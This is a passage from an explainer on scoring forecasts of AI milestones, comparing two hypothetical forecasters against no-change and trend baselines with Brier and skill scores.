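Ana chose easy questions, mostly about remote milestones, and AI reached only one of them. She didn't expect that one and wrongly expected two others. Ben chose milestones that experts disagreed about, and AI reached six. He expected five of those six, along with two that AI didn't reach. The no-change forecast gives every milestone a 0% chance. The trend forecast gives a 100% chance to any milestone that AI would reach in time if recent progress continued. The trend forecast gets nine of Ana's questions right and five of Ben's.

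| | Ana's easy questions | Ben's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Forecaster's correct answers | 7 | 7 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No-change forecast's correct answers | 9 | 4 |
| No-change forecast's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Trend forecast's correct answers | 9 | 5 |
| Trend forecast's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A skill score reduces this comparison to one number, which is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Zero means the forecaster only matched the baseline, and 1 means the forecasts were perfect. Against the no-change forecast, Ana gets 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.10 = −1.2, and Ben gets 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.60 = 0.63. Against the trend forecast, Ben still gets 0.56. Ana's readers would have done better to assume that nothing would change. Ben gave his readers information they couldn't have got from either baseline.

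Making the no-change forecast completely certain is slightly unfair. With a 10% chance for every milestone instead, it would score 0.09 on Ana's questions and 0.49 on Ben's, so Ana would still do worse than it and Ben would still do better.

Ben's record is less impressive than his skill score suggests. Answering yes to all ten of his questions would have been right six times, and guessing by coin toss would have a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. If he kept up the same rate over fifty independent questions, guessing by coin toss would do as well only about once in three hundred tries.
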